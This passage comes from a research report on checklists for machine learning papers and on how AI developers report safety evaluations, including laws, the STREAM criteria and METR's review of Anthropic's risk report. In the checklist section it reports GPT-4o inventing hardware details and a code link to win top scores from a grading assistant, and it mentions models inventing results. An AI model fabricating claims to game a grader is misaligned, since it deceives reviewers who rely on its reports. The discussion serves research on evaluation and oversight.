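Goldberg and colleagues also received 78 responses from 63 people to a survey afterwards. About 70% found the assistant useful, and about 70% planned to change their paper or checklist, each with a margin of error of roughly 11 percentage points. Beforehand, about 90% of the same people had expected the suggestions to be useful. Users who skipped the final survey had started with similar expectations to those who answered it, and from this the researchers infer no significant selection bias. But similar expectations can't show whether users who were disappointed by the assistant were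 less likely to respond.

Authors described problems in 52 of the responses. Twenty said that the feedback was inaccurate and 14 that it was too strict. GPT-4 misclassified one author's thought experiment as a real experiment and generated a request for details of the setup. In another case, it misclassified a paper as involving human subjects because the paper discussed "interpretability".

GPT-4's ratings were a poor way to pick out bad checklists because every submission got "needs improvement" on 8 to 13 of the 15 questions, and more than half got it on at least 12. Some of those papers may have needed that much work, but GPT-4 also suggested changes when it found no problem with an answer. In one example, its feedback confirmed that the paper contained no theory and that N/A was correct, but still included a suggestion to outline the assumptions behind the statistical models.

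Authors submitted 40 papers a second time, after changing at least one justification in 39 of them and at least one answer in 22. More than half of the rewritten justifications were at least twice as long as before. Goldberg and colleagues compared only the checklists, so the longer justifications could describe better papers or the same papers at greater length. The survey suggests that authors worked more on the checklist than on the paper. Fourteen said they would improve their justifications, while six said they would add details about experiments, datasets or computing to the paper.

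Part of the change in ratings between submissions was probably noise. When authors changed neither the answer nor the justification, the rating still improved 7% of the time and got worse 12% of the time, although some of those authors may have edited the paper. When authors rewrote the justification, the rating improved 13% of the time and got worse 5% of the time.

The researchers then tested whether authors could cheat if a conference used such an assistant to judge papers. They had a second model, GPT-4o, rewrite the checklist justifications in response to the assistant's feedback. It had three attempts and was not allowed to change the paper. Average scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions.

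Some of that gain may have come from clearer wording, but the researchers also found that GPT-4o had described hardware that neither the paper nor the original justification mentioned, and had made up a web address for the code. The assistant gave both the top score. It couldn't open the link, but it had the paper's text and could have checked it for the hardware. The assistant was evidently scoring justifications partly on how convincing they sounded.

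Authors gain nothing by fooling a private assistant, but they would have a strong reason to if its scores affected acceptance. NeurIPS (2024) concluded that the assistant could help authors but "may be a poor substitute for human review".

### Newer models

GPT-4 came out in 2023 and is several generations old, so its mistakes are a poor guide to what a conference could achieve today. In a more controlled experiment by Liu and Shah, cited in the survey *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025), even early models verified checklist items with 86.6% accuracy. Half of the errors arose because the models lacked a necessary ability that current models have, such as reading figures.

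The later systems are also fast. *CheckSupport* (Tripathi, Enwerem and colleagues, 2026) tested a program that chooses a reporting checklist for a manuscript and completes it with evidence from the text. The program chose the right checklist 90% of the time and completed 88% of the items correctly. It averaged 12.5 seconds per manuscript on an ordinary processor, whereas the doctoral student at BMJ Open needed 87 minutes to check eight items.

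An accuracy of 88% is less impressive when false answers are rare. If authors answered Yes to 1,000 questions and 50 of those answers were false, a model that judged both true and false answers with 88% accuracy would flag 44 of the false ones and 114 of the true ones, so 72% of its flags would be wrong. A conference could use the flags to decide which papers a person should check, but it couldn't fairly reject papers based on the flags alone. A program that completes the form for authors also removes any benefit they get from thinking about the questions.

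Accuracy also depends on the type of question. *Agreement Between Large Language Models, Human Reviewers, and Authors* (2026) compared GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro with the original authors and a five-person panel on STROBE, a 22-item guideline for observational studies in medicine. The models agreed perfectly with the human reviewers on standard formatting items but less often on complex items about methods. Assessing those complex items can be subjective, so the models weren't necessarily wrong when they disagreed. But an organiser would still have to decide whose judgement to accept, and questions about methods usually matter most.

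A current model would probably detect that a paper lacks a hardware description. But the paper's text isn't enough to establish whether the authors used the hardware they report, or whether their error bars come from real runs. Someone has to look at the data or the computation to verify these claims.

Language models can also help check published results. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) had a language model reanalyse the original data from published studies. For studies that people had also reanalysed, the model reached the same conclusion as the original in 95% of cases, and the human analysts did in 83%. The model recovered the original effect size to within 0.05 in 40% of cases, compared with 28% for the analysts.

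A higher rate of agreement with the original study doesn't necessarily mean a better check, because the study may be wrong and the model may have learned its conclusion during training. The approach suits studies with shared data and short computations, but machine learning results often depend on long training runs, which cost far more to repeat.

### Badges for working code

At some computer science conferences, volunteers already test whether the code and data behind a paper are documented and work. This is called artifact evaluation, and papers that pass receive a badge. Keita and Homan, in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, point out that authors can decline without penalty and that most venues evaluate artifacts after accepting the paper. An author whose code would fail can therefore skip the evaluation and miss only the badge.

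A study by Olszewski and colleagues examined nearly 750 machine learning papers published over ten years at four leading security conferences. Only 40% came with code or other artifacts, and only 44% of those artifacts ran, so about 18% of the papers had working code. Neither figure improved significantly after the conferences set up committees to evaluate artifacts. The committees may still have helped authors who volunteered for evaluation, but there may have been too few of them to change the overall figures much.

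Even a perfect system of badges wouldn't verify a paper's results, because the volunteers establish only that the code can produce results, not that it produced the numbers in the paper. This is partly deliberate. Keita and Homan describe a 2023 panel of systems researchers who agreed that the evaluation should aim to make artifacts available and reusable, not to confirm exact numbers.

### Logs, scripts and signed records

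Two proposals from 2026 would tie a paper's numbers more closely to the authors' experiments. Hicsonmez and colleagues assume that many authors will never release their code, so they ask for two things that are easier to share.

The first is the log that training software records as an experiment runs, including how the model's performance changed over time. Authors would submit logs for every experiment behind an empirical claim, and reviewers would compare them with the paper. Most researchers already keep such logs, so Hicsonmez and colleagues expect submitting them to add about as much work as completing the NeurIPS checklist. CVPR 2026 let authors upload logs, but mainly to show how much computing they had used.

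The second is a script that recalculates the paper's scores. Authors would submit the model's saved predictions, usually with the correct answers, and a reviewer would run the script in an online notebook. The reviewer wouldn't need to train the model or have a copy of it. Five experienced reviewers tried this on two examples. They took about 5 minutes on average for a short script that used standard libraries, and between 45 minutes and an hour for a longer one with a custom metric.

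A reviewer with six papers, the default load at ACL 2023, would need an extra half hour to six hours for this. Hicsonmez and colleagues suggest giving the task to only one or a few of each paper's reviewers. The times are a rough guide at best, because the researchers prepared both scripts themselves and ordinary authors may write messier ones.

Authors could forge the log or the predictions. To make that much harder, Keita and Homan propose that authors run each experiment under an observer program. It would record the scores, the hardware activity, and digital fingerprints of the code, settings and output, without reading the data. An independent service would then sign the record with a key that the authors don't have. If anyone later changed a single character of the record, the signature would no longer match. Keita and Homan have built a working version, K-Veritas, and call on conferences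 to require such signed records.

They show mathematically that a forger could get a false record accepted only by breaking the signature or the fingerprinting method, which is practically impossible. But an accepted record proves only that nobody changed it after the run. If an experiment were dishonest from the start, the service would still sign an accurate record of it.

| Check | What it could catch | What it would miss |
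|---|---|---|
| Artifact evaluation | Missing or broken code | Numbers that came from a different run or from no run at all |
| Experiment logs | Numbers that don't match the recorded training | Edited or selected logs, and models that looked up the answers |
| Metric script | Mistakes in calculating or copying a score | Forged predictions |
| Signed record | Numbers or logs changed after the run | Runs outside the observer, a tampered operating system, and programs that only pretend to train |

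An author who trained a model on the test data could pass all four checks. The code would run, the logs and predictions would be real, and the signature would be valid. Someone would have to read the code or examine the data to discover the problem.

Keita and Homan are less worried about programs that pretend to train. The observer would flag a claim of heavy training without matching hardware activity, and they argue that someone who runs enough computation to avoid being flagged has done most of the work of real research. That seems doubtful, because a program can keep a processor busy and print invented scores without a working method, and finding one is usually the hard part.

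The signed record has a clearer advantage against selective reporting. It would show how many times the authors ran an experiment under the observer and how many of those runs they kept, so a reader could see that a score was the best of 20 runs. However, authors could still do trial runs without the observer.

Checks that catch mistakes and selective reporting may matter more than checks designed only for forgery, because they could correct more papers. Keita and Homan cite a meta-analysis by Fanelli in which about 2% of scientists admitted to having fabricated, falsified or modified data at least once, while up to 34% admitted to other questionable practices. People probably underreport both.

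Software that writes papers can have similar checks built in. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026) describes an AI research system that stores every value its experiments produce and then checks each number in the draft against them. If a number in the abstract or results has no match, the system rejects the draft. The model that writes the paper can read the stored values but can't change them. This guards against a model that invents results, but the researchers running the system could still alter the stored values. A conference would therefore need someone independent to keep them.

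## What must AI developers report about safety evaluations, and do they?

Unlike conference papers, system cards usually don't go through reviewers before publication. The company that built the model typically chooses the tests, runs most of them, interprets the results and publishes the document, often on the day it releases the model. Until 2025, companies largely decided for themselves what to include. The European Union, California and New York have since adopted rules on safety reports, and researchers have begun to compare system cards with detailed checklists.

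### What a reader needs to know

Suppose a company reports in a system card that its model scored 40% on a test of the laboratory skills needed to make a biological weapon. Readers need details that companies often leave out to judge whether that score is reassuring. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out the details that reports on chemical and biological tests should contain.

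Readers need to know which version of the model the company tested, because an early version may be less capable than the one it later releases. They also need to know which safeguards were switched on. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests may get a low score because it refused, which doesn't show what someone could get from it by tricking it into answering. McCaslin and colleagues say that companies should ideally test models both with and without safeguards. They add that models with safeguards have sometimes scored higher than those without, which suggests that the training used to remove refusals can also damage a model's abilities.

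A low score can also mean that the testers didn't try very hard. Results depend on the instructions they give the model, the tools it can use and how much computation it can use for each answer. Researchers call drawing out a model's abilities in these ways "elicitation". If a report doesn't describe it, readers can't tell whether the model lacks an ability or the test failed to bring it out.

The number of runs matters because a model may fail a task once and succeed the next time. If it succeeds on 20% of attempts, it has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The second figure may matter more to someone who can keep trying. The number of questions matters too. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included a private 33-question test of bioweapons knowledge, and a score of 50% on a test that size has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points.

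A model's test scores are easier to interpret alongside human scores. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared its results on six tests only with those of other Gemini models. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, added published scores from human experts. Gemini had beaten the experts on three tests and may have matched them on the other three. However, the experts had answered a harder version of the virology test, so that comparison favors the model.

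The difference between those versions also affected OpenAI's report on its model o3. OpenAI gave o3 and an earlier model, o1, virology questions that each had a single correct choice, and both scored 59%. When the test's designers later asked the models to find every correct choice, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, an improvement that didn't show up in the easier format. The designers hadn't yet published their recommended method when OpenAI's report came out, so OpenAI can hardly be blamed for not following it, but readers needed to know that the format might matter.

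Finally, readers need to know what result would have changed the company's conclusion, because a company that sets no threshold beforehand can find a reason to dismiss almost any score. In an example from McCaslin and colleagues, an imaginary developer registers in advance that a score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert laboratory skills. A higher score would be weak evidence that it has them and would lead to more tests.

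### The rules in late 2026

The three sets of rules differ most in who sees the full report and in how much a company can be fined.

| | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Enforcement powers from August 2, 2026 | Took effect January 1, 2026 | Due to take effect January 1, 2027 |
| Main audience | The EU's AI Office | The public | The public and a new state office |
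| Redactions | None for the AI Office, unless national security law requires them | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security | Allowed in published documents |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their most powerful general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Code of Practice describes one way to comply. Companies don't have to follow it, but those that don't must show in some other way that they meet the law (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The fines in the table come from the AI Act, not the Code.

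Companies that sign the Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) agree to give the AI Office a model report by the time they release a model. In some cases they can send an interim version first and the full one up to 15 business days later. In the report, they must justify why they consider the risks acceptable and describe foreseeable conditions in which that justification would no longer hold. They must also describe their evaluations and the limitations of those evaluations, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Companies must normally update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months.

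The public sees much less. Signatories have to publish a summary only to the extent needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

The AI Office can request information beyond the report, get access to the model and evaluate it. The Code also calls for companies to use independent evaluators, except when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or when they can't find a qualified evaluator. The EU therefore has the strongest verification provisions of the three. But outside researchers can't measure how complete the reports are unless companies publish them.

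California's legislature justified SB 53 by finding that voluntary reports were inconsistent. It called for "Mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" in that finding, which *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026) reprints in a dataset of safety rules. The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

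Large developers must also publish a transparency report when they release a new model, and this can be part of the system card. The report must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require it to give the number of runs, the elicitation methods or a comparison with human performance, so a short summary that leaves out most of the items in STREAM could still comply.

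SB 53 also covers models that a company uses internally, which may be more capable than any it has released. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

Developers that redact a published document must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it. They must keep the full version for five years. No agency has to compare each report with the underlying tests. The state attorney general can sue over a missing report, a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or a failure to follow the framework. The law also protects employees who report certain dangers, and they may be best placed to know that a report is wrong.

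New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. It requires large developers to publish information about their safety measures and to report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred. California generally allows 15 days. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee large developers and publish annual reports. The attorney general can sue developers that fail to submit required reports or that make false statements.

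The state fines are small for the largest companies. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of the revenue threshold for a large developer. In the EU, a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined €300 million. The state laws could also be challenged in court. In December 2025, the US president ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to contest state AI laws.

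### Voluntary standards

The laws leave most of the detail to companies, and several groups have tried to supply it. *EvalCards* (2025) notes that the original 2019 model card template has a section on ethical considerations but no dedicated structure for safety evaluations.

STREAM is the most detailed attempt to fill this gap for chemical and biological tests. It has 28 criteria in six groups: the threat, how the test is built and graded, elicitation, performance, comparison scores and interpretation. Some apply only to certain tests, such as those with human graders. A report gets one point for meeting a criterion in full, half a point for meeting the minimum and nothing otherwise. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society.

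McCaslin and colleagues designed the criteria to make box-ticking harder. A report must give specifics, such as the experience of the people who wrote the questions, rather than just describe how the test was developed. The information must be in the report itself, so a company gets no credit for human scores that appear only in the paper that introduced the test. The researchers found that they could answer many of the criteria in a few sentences.

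Like CONSORT, STREAM assesses only reporting, so a company can meet every criterion with a badly designed test. McCaslin and colleagues cite CONSORT as a precedent and call the NeurIPS checklist perhaps the most successful reporting standard in machine learning. Its measured effects, however, have been less impressive than its adoption.

STREAM also has a procedure for details that would be dangerous to publish, such as how to carry out a critical step in making a weapon. The company can give them to an independent organisation, such as a government AI safety institute, and include that organisation's statement in the report. The company can also redact most of a sample question as long as readers can still see how difficult the task is. This is a sensible compromise, but readers have to trust the outside organisation, so they need to know how much it saw and whether the company could edit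 its statement.

Guidance from governments is less specific to system cards. In January 2026 the US standards agency NIST released draft voluntary practices for automated benchmark tests, with advice on analysing and reporting the results. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported error bars in its own evaluation of the model GLM-5.2 and described its methods in appendices, which companies could also do. An international network of government institutes, NAAIMES (2026), published best practices for automated tests in July. These are for outside evaluators who run existing tests, so they don't settle what a developer should disclose about its own tests.

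Some checklists go to an evaluator instead of the public. In its *Progress Report* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, describes an "assurance checklist" that OpenAI answered when METR evaluated GPT-5. METR says the answers increased its confidence that its results weren't misleading. METR was testing the model itself, so it had more opportunity than a conference reviewer to notice an answer that didn't fit what it saw.

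METR (2025) has also released a template for the safety framework that companies write under the EU Code, with sections on what model reports should contain and when to update them. Anyone can copy the template, which saves work for smaller developers but makes a well-organised framework weak evidence that a company is careful.

### How complete are the published reports?

Reed and colleagues checked three system cards from spring 2025 against the STREAM reporting criteria, judging each chemical or biological benchmark on the criteria that applied to it. OpenAI's system card for o3 at least partly met 11 of 20 criteria for a test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. For their best-documented tests, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 met 11 of 23 criteria and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro met 5 of 19.

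The companies could improve a good deal by copying one another. Of the 23 criteria that Reed and colleagues counted, 16 were met in part or in full by at least one report. For the virology test, Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while the other two companies gave human scores but no confidence intervals. Adding either would take a sentence, much as conference authors can easily report the hardware they used.

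No report met the other seven criteria, including some of the most important. None gave an example question or a full description of elicitation, and none stated concretely what evidence would have overturned its conclusions. Anthropic came closest on the last point by publishing thresholds for individual tests, but it didn't say how it would combine them into a decision. Companies may have practical reasons for some of these gaps, since a description of elicitation could help an attacker or a competitor, and a published question can end up in another model's training data. Reed and colleagues answer that a single example carries little risk of this and that companies could show the rest to a third party.

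These results probably overstate how much the average developer reports. Reed and colleagues chose companies with comparatively detailed reports, and some other companies had published no reports for their leading models. But the three reports came out before STREAM, so the companies couldn't have known the criteria. The comparison is useful as a baseline but can't show whether STREAM has changed reporting.

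The grading also involved judgement. Two analysts assessed most tests separately, and all three researchers then resolved any disagreements, but only one analyst did the first assessment of the Gemini report. The companies' safety teams could comment on the results. All three researchers had helped write STREAM, and someone less committed to it might have questioned whether each criterion should count.

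The Foundation Model Transparency Index is a broader measure. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score companies on 100 indicators, most of which concern matters other than safety tests, such as training data, computing power and how people use the model. In the 2025 edition, the average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The fall doesn't necessarily mean that companies became more secretive, because the researchers changed many indicators and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. IBM's score shows that a company can disclose far more than most do, but IBM has fewer secrets about frontier models to protect than OpenAI or Anthropic.

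*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) collects passages from companies' public documents that match the safety measures in the Code's third draft. These passages show where companies had already committed to something similar, but not whether they kept those commitments or whether their reports would satisfy the final Code.

Larger surveys are becoming possible. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) presents a system that has processed 101,843 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks and looks for missing details. Its coverage is uneven because it depends on results that people have contributed to a shared repository or that its software has collected. It does not assess whether a score is good enough for safety. Like the studies that count items in conference papers, it can find omissions in the public record but not false statements.

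### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Checking whether a report is accurate requires access to the company's own data. Anthropic has given METR this access several times, most extensively in autumn 2026.

Anthropic publishes periodic risk reports as well as system cards. METR (2026) reviewed part of the February report, in which Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research. METR agreed with this conclusion because of evidence outside the report, including its own tests of the model, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the report. That evidence included a staff survey that METR considered too small and too crudely worded to provide much evidence about the risk, and Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one. Anthropic then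 planned changes to the report, and METR published a second version of its review to cover them.

The next one, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, ran to 186 pages. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, welcomed it for revealing a lot that the company didn't have to disclose, assuming the company hadn't left out the worst. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast.

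The factor of two matters because Anthropic's own safety policy uses it as a threshold. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic reaches the threshold when it observes or expects its models' abilities to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, provided that AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the review.

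In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had read the private version of the report, which was less definite than the public one. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up in the private version was just below two, and the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

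Anthropic's public statement matched its central estimate, which the company considered more likely too high than too low. But the statement left out the uncertainty, which mattered more than usual because the estimate was so close to the threshold. A reader of the public report would have had no reason to suspect that Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold. STREAM calls for a measure of uncertainty with every test result, and the same requirement here would have exposed the problem without outside review.

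METR published a separate estimate of the current pace of improvement. Brinsa reports that most of the METR team thought that in October Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is a combined index of benchmark scores, which rose at about 1.9 times its earlier rate. Other assumptions about task difficulty give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

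Readers can't see much of the evidence that persuaded METR to settle on two. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors go faster. METR could say that Anthropic had redacted something and whether its findings depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. By METR's own account, this left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal."

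Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He conceded that the redactions would make METR's work harder for outsiders to check, but defended them, saying the material was commercially sensitive and might teach rivals to speed up. That argument is partly about safety, since faster competitors would leave everyone less time to prepare. But a company could use it to withhold almost anything about its progress, and outsiders can't test it without seeing the evidence.

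Commentators disagreed less about the redactions than one might expect. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) would have preferred fewer but accepted them as necessary to get the assessment at all, and proposed that Congress subpoena the full version. Under the EU Code, a regulator would already be entitled to an unredacted model report, but the Code mainly covers models on the European market, and several of the models METR studied were internal.

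The terms of METR's work have varied from one review to the next, which makes it harder to know how much weight each can bear:

| Review | What METR worked from | Anthropic's rights over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Company data, a questionnaire, an interview and ten business days of access to the model | Could review and edit it, with METR approving the final version |
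| Misalignment section of the August report, October | The internal risk report only | Could veto or redact it, but redacted nothing |
| Automated research section and acceleration, November | The private report, extensive internal data and staff interviews | Could redact any non-public information |

METR (2026) wrote the first of these for the model's system card, under an unpaid agreement. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote the second, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call it relatively lightweight and say that Anthropic's comments led only to minor changes, which clarified the wording and improved part of their methodology. For the third, METR had the most data but didn't test the unreleased models itself, so it depended on Anthropic's records being accurate.

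The check also came late. METR published its view of the July models almost four months after the date the report covered, and Anthropic had released newer models by then. In the same week, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. That leaves open whether the July models had already met the threshold.

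## What does the evidence imply for required safety reports?

The new AI reporting rules are so recent that no study appears to have measured whether they change how companies test their models. The evidence on checklists comes from researchers who submit papers. Applying it to companies is an inference, and the two groups differ in important ways.

Safety reports have some advantages over conference checklists. Tens of thousands of authors fill in the checklists, often close to a deadline. The main safety reports come from a few companies with legal and policy staff, so a regulator could read them all. Companies can also be fined for false statements, whereas NeurIPS has no specific penalty for a false checklist answer.

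Other differences make honest reporting harder for companies. An author who admits a paper has no error bars risks a slightly worse review, but a company that reports a dangerous ability may have to delay a product. Researchers get credit for publishing their methods, while companies treat many of theirs as trade secrets. Some details of biological tests could also help an attacker. Outsiders can't easily repeat the tests because they would need the private questions and often a version of the model without its safeguards.

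### A legal duty that many sponsors ignored

The closest precedent is a US law on clinical trials, the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 (FDAAA). It requires the sponsors of certain drug and device trials (the organisations or people responsible for them) to post results on the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov within one year of measuring the last participant for the main outcome. A bad trial result, like a bad safety test result, can make a product fail, so some sponsors have a reason not to report it.

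DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, examined the 4,209 trials they could identify as due to report results by September 2019. Sponsors had reported 40.9% on time and 63.8% overall, whether on time or late, which left 1,523 trials without results. The share reported on time had not improved since July 2018.

This was probably better than before, but it is hard to tell by how much. *Compliance with results reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov* found that sponsors reported results within a year for only 13.4% of trials that ended between 2008 and August 2012. DeVito and colleagues point out that early studies like this one included trials the law didn't cover, because a rule clarifying the law's scope took effect only in 2017.

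After adjustment for other differences, companies' odds of reporting on time were about three times those of sponsors outside industry and the US government, such as universities. Sponsors with many registered trials also did far better than those with few. Tidmarsh notes in *FDA Focuses on Closing the Clinical Trial Reporting Gap for Research Integrity* that large companies typically have departments that handle such duties. This is encouraging for AI because the companies that the rules cover are large and release models regularly.

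But once a trial was overdue, companies were more likely than universities to leave it unreported. Perhaps universities more often miss the deadline because nobody is in charge of reporting, while companies have staff for it and more often miss the deadline because they have a reason to withhold the result. The study can't confirm this because it didn't examine whether the missing results were unfavourable.

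By 2025 the maximum fine for reporting trial results late was $14,724 per study per day, according to *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies*. A one-year delay could therefore cost a sponsor about $5.4 million, more than five times California's maximum for a violation of its AI law. DeVito and colleagues found no record of any fine by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforces the law, though they estimated that it could have collected over $4 billion by September 2019.

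The FDA has since acted more often, but still rarely. It usually begins with a warning called a pre-notice, which can be followed by a formal notice of noncompliance. FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* counted 232 pre-notices from 2013 to April 2026, or fewer than 20 a year, and eight formal notices. FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page on enforcement lists no fine for any of the eight. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports that two more companies received noncompliance letters in October 2026.

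In spring 2026 the FDA announced that 29.6% of the trials very likely to be covered by the reporting requirement had no results on the registry. That is lower than the 36.2% DeVito and colleagues found in 2019, but the two figures may not be comparable because, as King & Spalding's *FDA reminds sponsors and researchers to disclose clinical trial results to ClinicalTrials.gov* notes, the FDA didn't say which period it had examined.

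### What made sponsors report

The FDA's individual warnings seem to work. In December 2023, Califf, as head of the agency, wrote in *The Importance of Clinical Trial Transparency and FDA Oversight* that more than 90% of over 100 pre-notices had led sponsors to fix the problem. Some of those sponsors might have reported anyway, and the figure comes from the agency defending its own record. But it is far higher than the general rate of compliance, even though the FDA sends pre-notices only to sponsors who already appear to have broken the rules.

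Public exposure has a more mixed record. Researchers at Oxford's Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science run a website, *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, that lists US trials with overdue results and their sponsors because the FDA doesn't publicly track compliance. They were tracking the trials by early 2018, but the share reported on time stayed flat from that summer until at least September 2019.

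A similar tracker for the European register had a much greater effect in Britain, where Parliament pressed universities to report. In January 2019 the chair of a parliamentary committee wrote to more than fifty universities and other public bodies, telling them to post missing results by the summer and warning that the committee might call those who persistently failed to a public hearing. *Improving clinical trial transparency at UK universities* (Keestra, Rodgers and colleagues, 2022) followed 20 of the universities. Their average share of due trials with results rose from 29% in October 2018 to 91% in June 2021.

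The 29% average understates the starting rate, because it counts each university equally and eight of them had three or fewer trials due in 2018. Across all the trials in the study's table, the rate rose from 51% (119 of 232) to 93% (737 of 796), which is still a very large increase. Campaigners were also pressing universities at the time, so the letters may not explain all of it. But the tracker covered the whole European register, and Keestra and colleagues cite a rate of only 28% for 26 major European research institutions, so the tracker probably wasn't enough by itself.

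Private feedback achieved even less. Franzen, Salholz-Hillel and colleagues (2025), in *Improving research transparency with individualized report cards*, sent 92 researchers at a Berlin hospital a one-page assessment of how openly they had reported each of their trials, 155 in all, with instructions for fixing the gaps. Within a year, researchers had added links to published papers for six trials and posted summary results for one. The trials had ended at least four years earlier, so many of the researchers had probably moved on to other work.

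Sponsors may also comply better when a duty is part of a continuing relationship with the regulator. RAPS's *Study* (2026) describes research on the follow-up studies that companies must do, or agree to do, when the FDA approves a drug. Companies had completed these studies for nearly nine in ten of the drugs concerned and had published most of the results. The FDA attaches these duties to particular drugs, so it knows what to expect and from whom. An AI regulator would have the same advantage if it kept a list of covered models and the date each report is due.

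### Which lessons carry over

The IICARus trial found that requiring a form nobody checks does little to improve papers. But the researchers in that trial were already trying to publish a full paper, whereas some AI companies have released leading models without any report. A legal duty could make those companies much more likely to publish one. It would probably do less to make the report complete, since a company can satisfy California's law with a short summary.

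Checks by someone other than the author may change practice more than checklists alone. The best evidence from journals is one very small trial at BMJ Open, but the FDA's pre-notices also support this. The case for outside checks is stronger for safety reports than for papers, because readers can't repeat most of the tests. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show what such checks can add, but they depended on Anthropic's willingness to share private material. Giving regulators or auditors a legal right to see such material would therefore probably help more than requiring reports to cover more items.

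Authors readily report concrete facts, such as what hardware they used or how they housed their animals. They answer questions of judgement less well, as the empty explanations about risks at EMNLP 2025 show. The same is probably true of safety reports, because none of the system cards that Reed and colleagues examined stated concretely what evidence would have changed the company's conclusion. The cause may be different, since a company's lawyers may prefer a vague answer even when its scientists have a precise one. Either way, a regulator that scored reports by counting completed items would reward companies for completing the easy items.

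The EMNLP 2025 checklists showed that publishing answers doesn't make them careful. This applies less to AI companies, because journalists, rivals and investors read system cards, and a mistake in one can embarrass the company. But these readers can find only the mistakes that the published information exposes.

Clinical trials show why a second account of the same test is useful. *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications* (Talebi, Redberg and Ross, 2020) compared registry entries with papers in high-impact journals for phase III trials, the large trials that usually precede a drug's approval. It found at least one discrepancy in 74% of the trials. A discrepancy doesn't show which version is wrong or whether the difference matters to patients, but the researchers could find it only because the results had appeared in two places. A safety test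 often appears only in the company's own report, so readers have no second account that could reveal a false number.

### Turning one question into checkable fields

If a regulator's form includes the question "Did you test for dangerous biological capability?", a company can truthfully answer Yes after a single careless test, and the answer gives readers almost nothing to check. The table replaces the question with nine fields, filled in for an imaginary model.

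| Field | Example entry | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Model tested | The release version, and a copy trained not to refuse | Compare digital fingerprints of the files with the company's release records |
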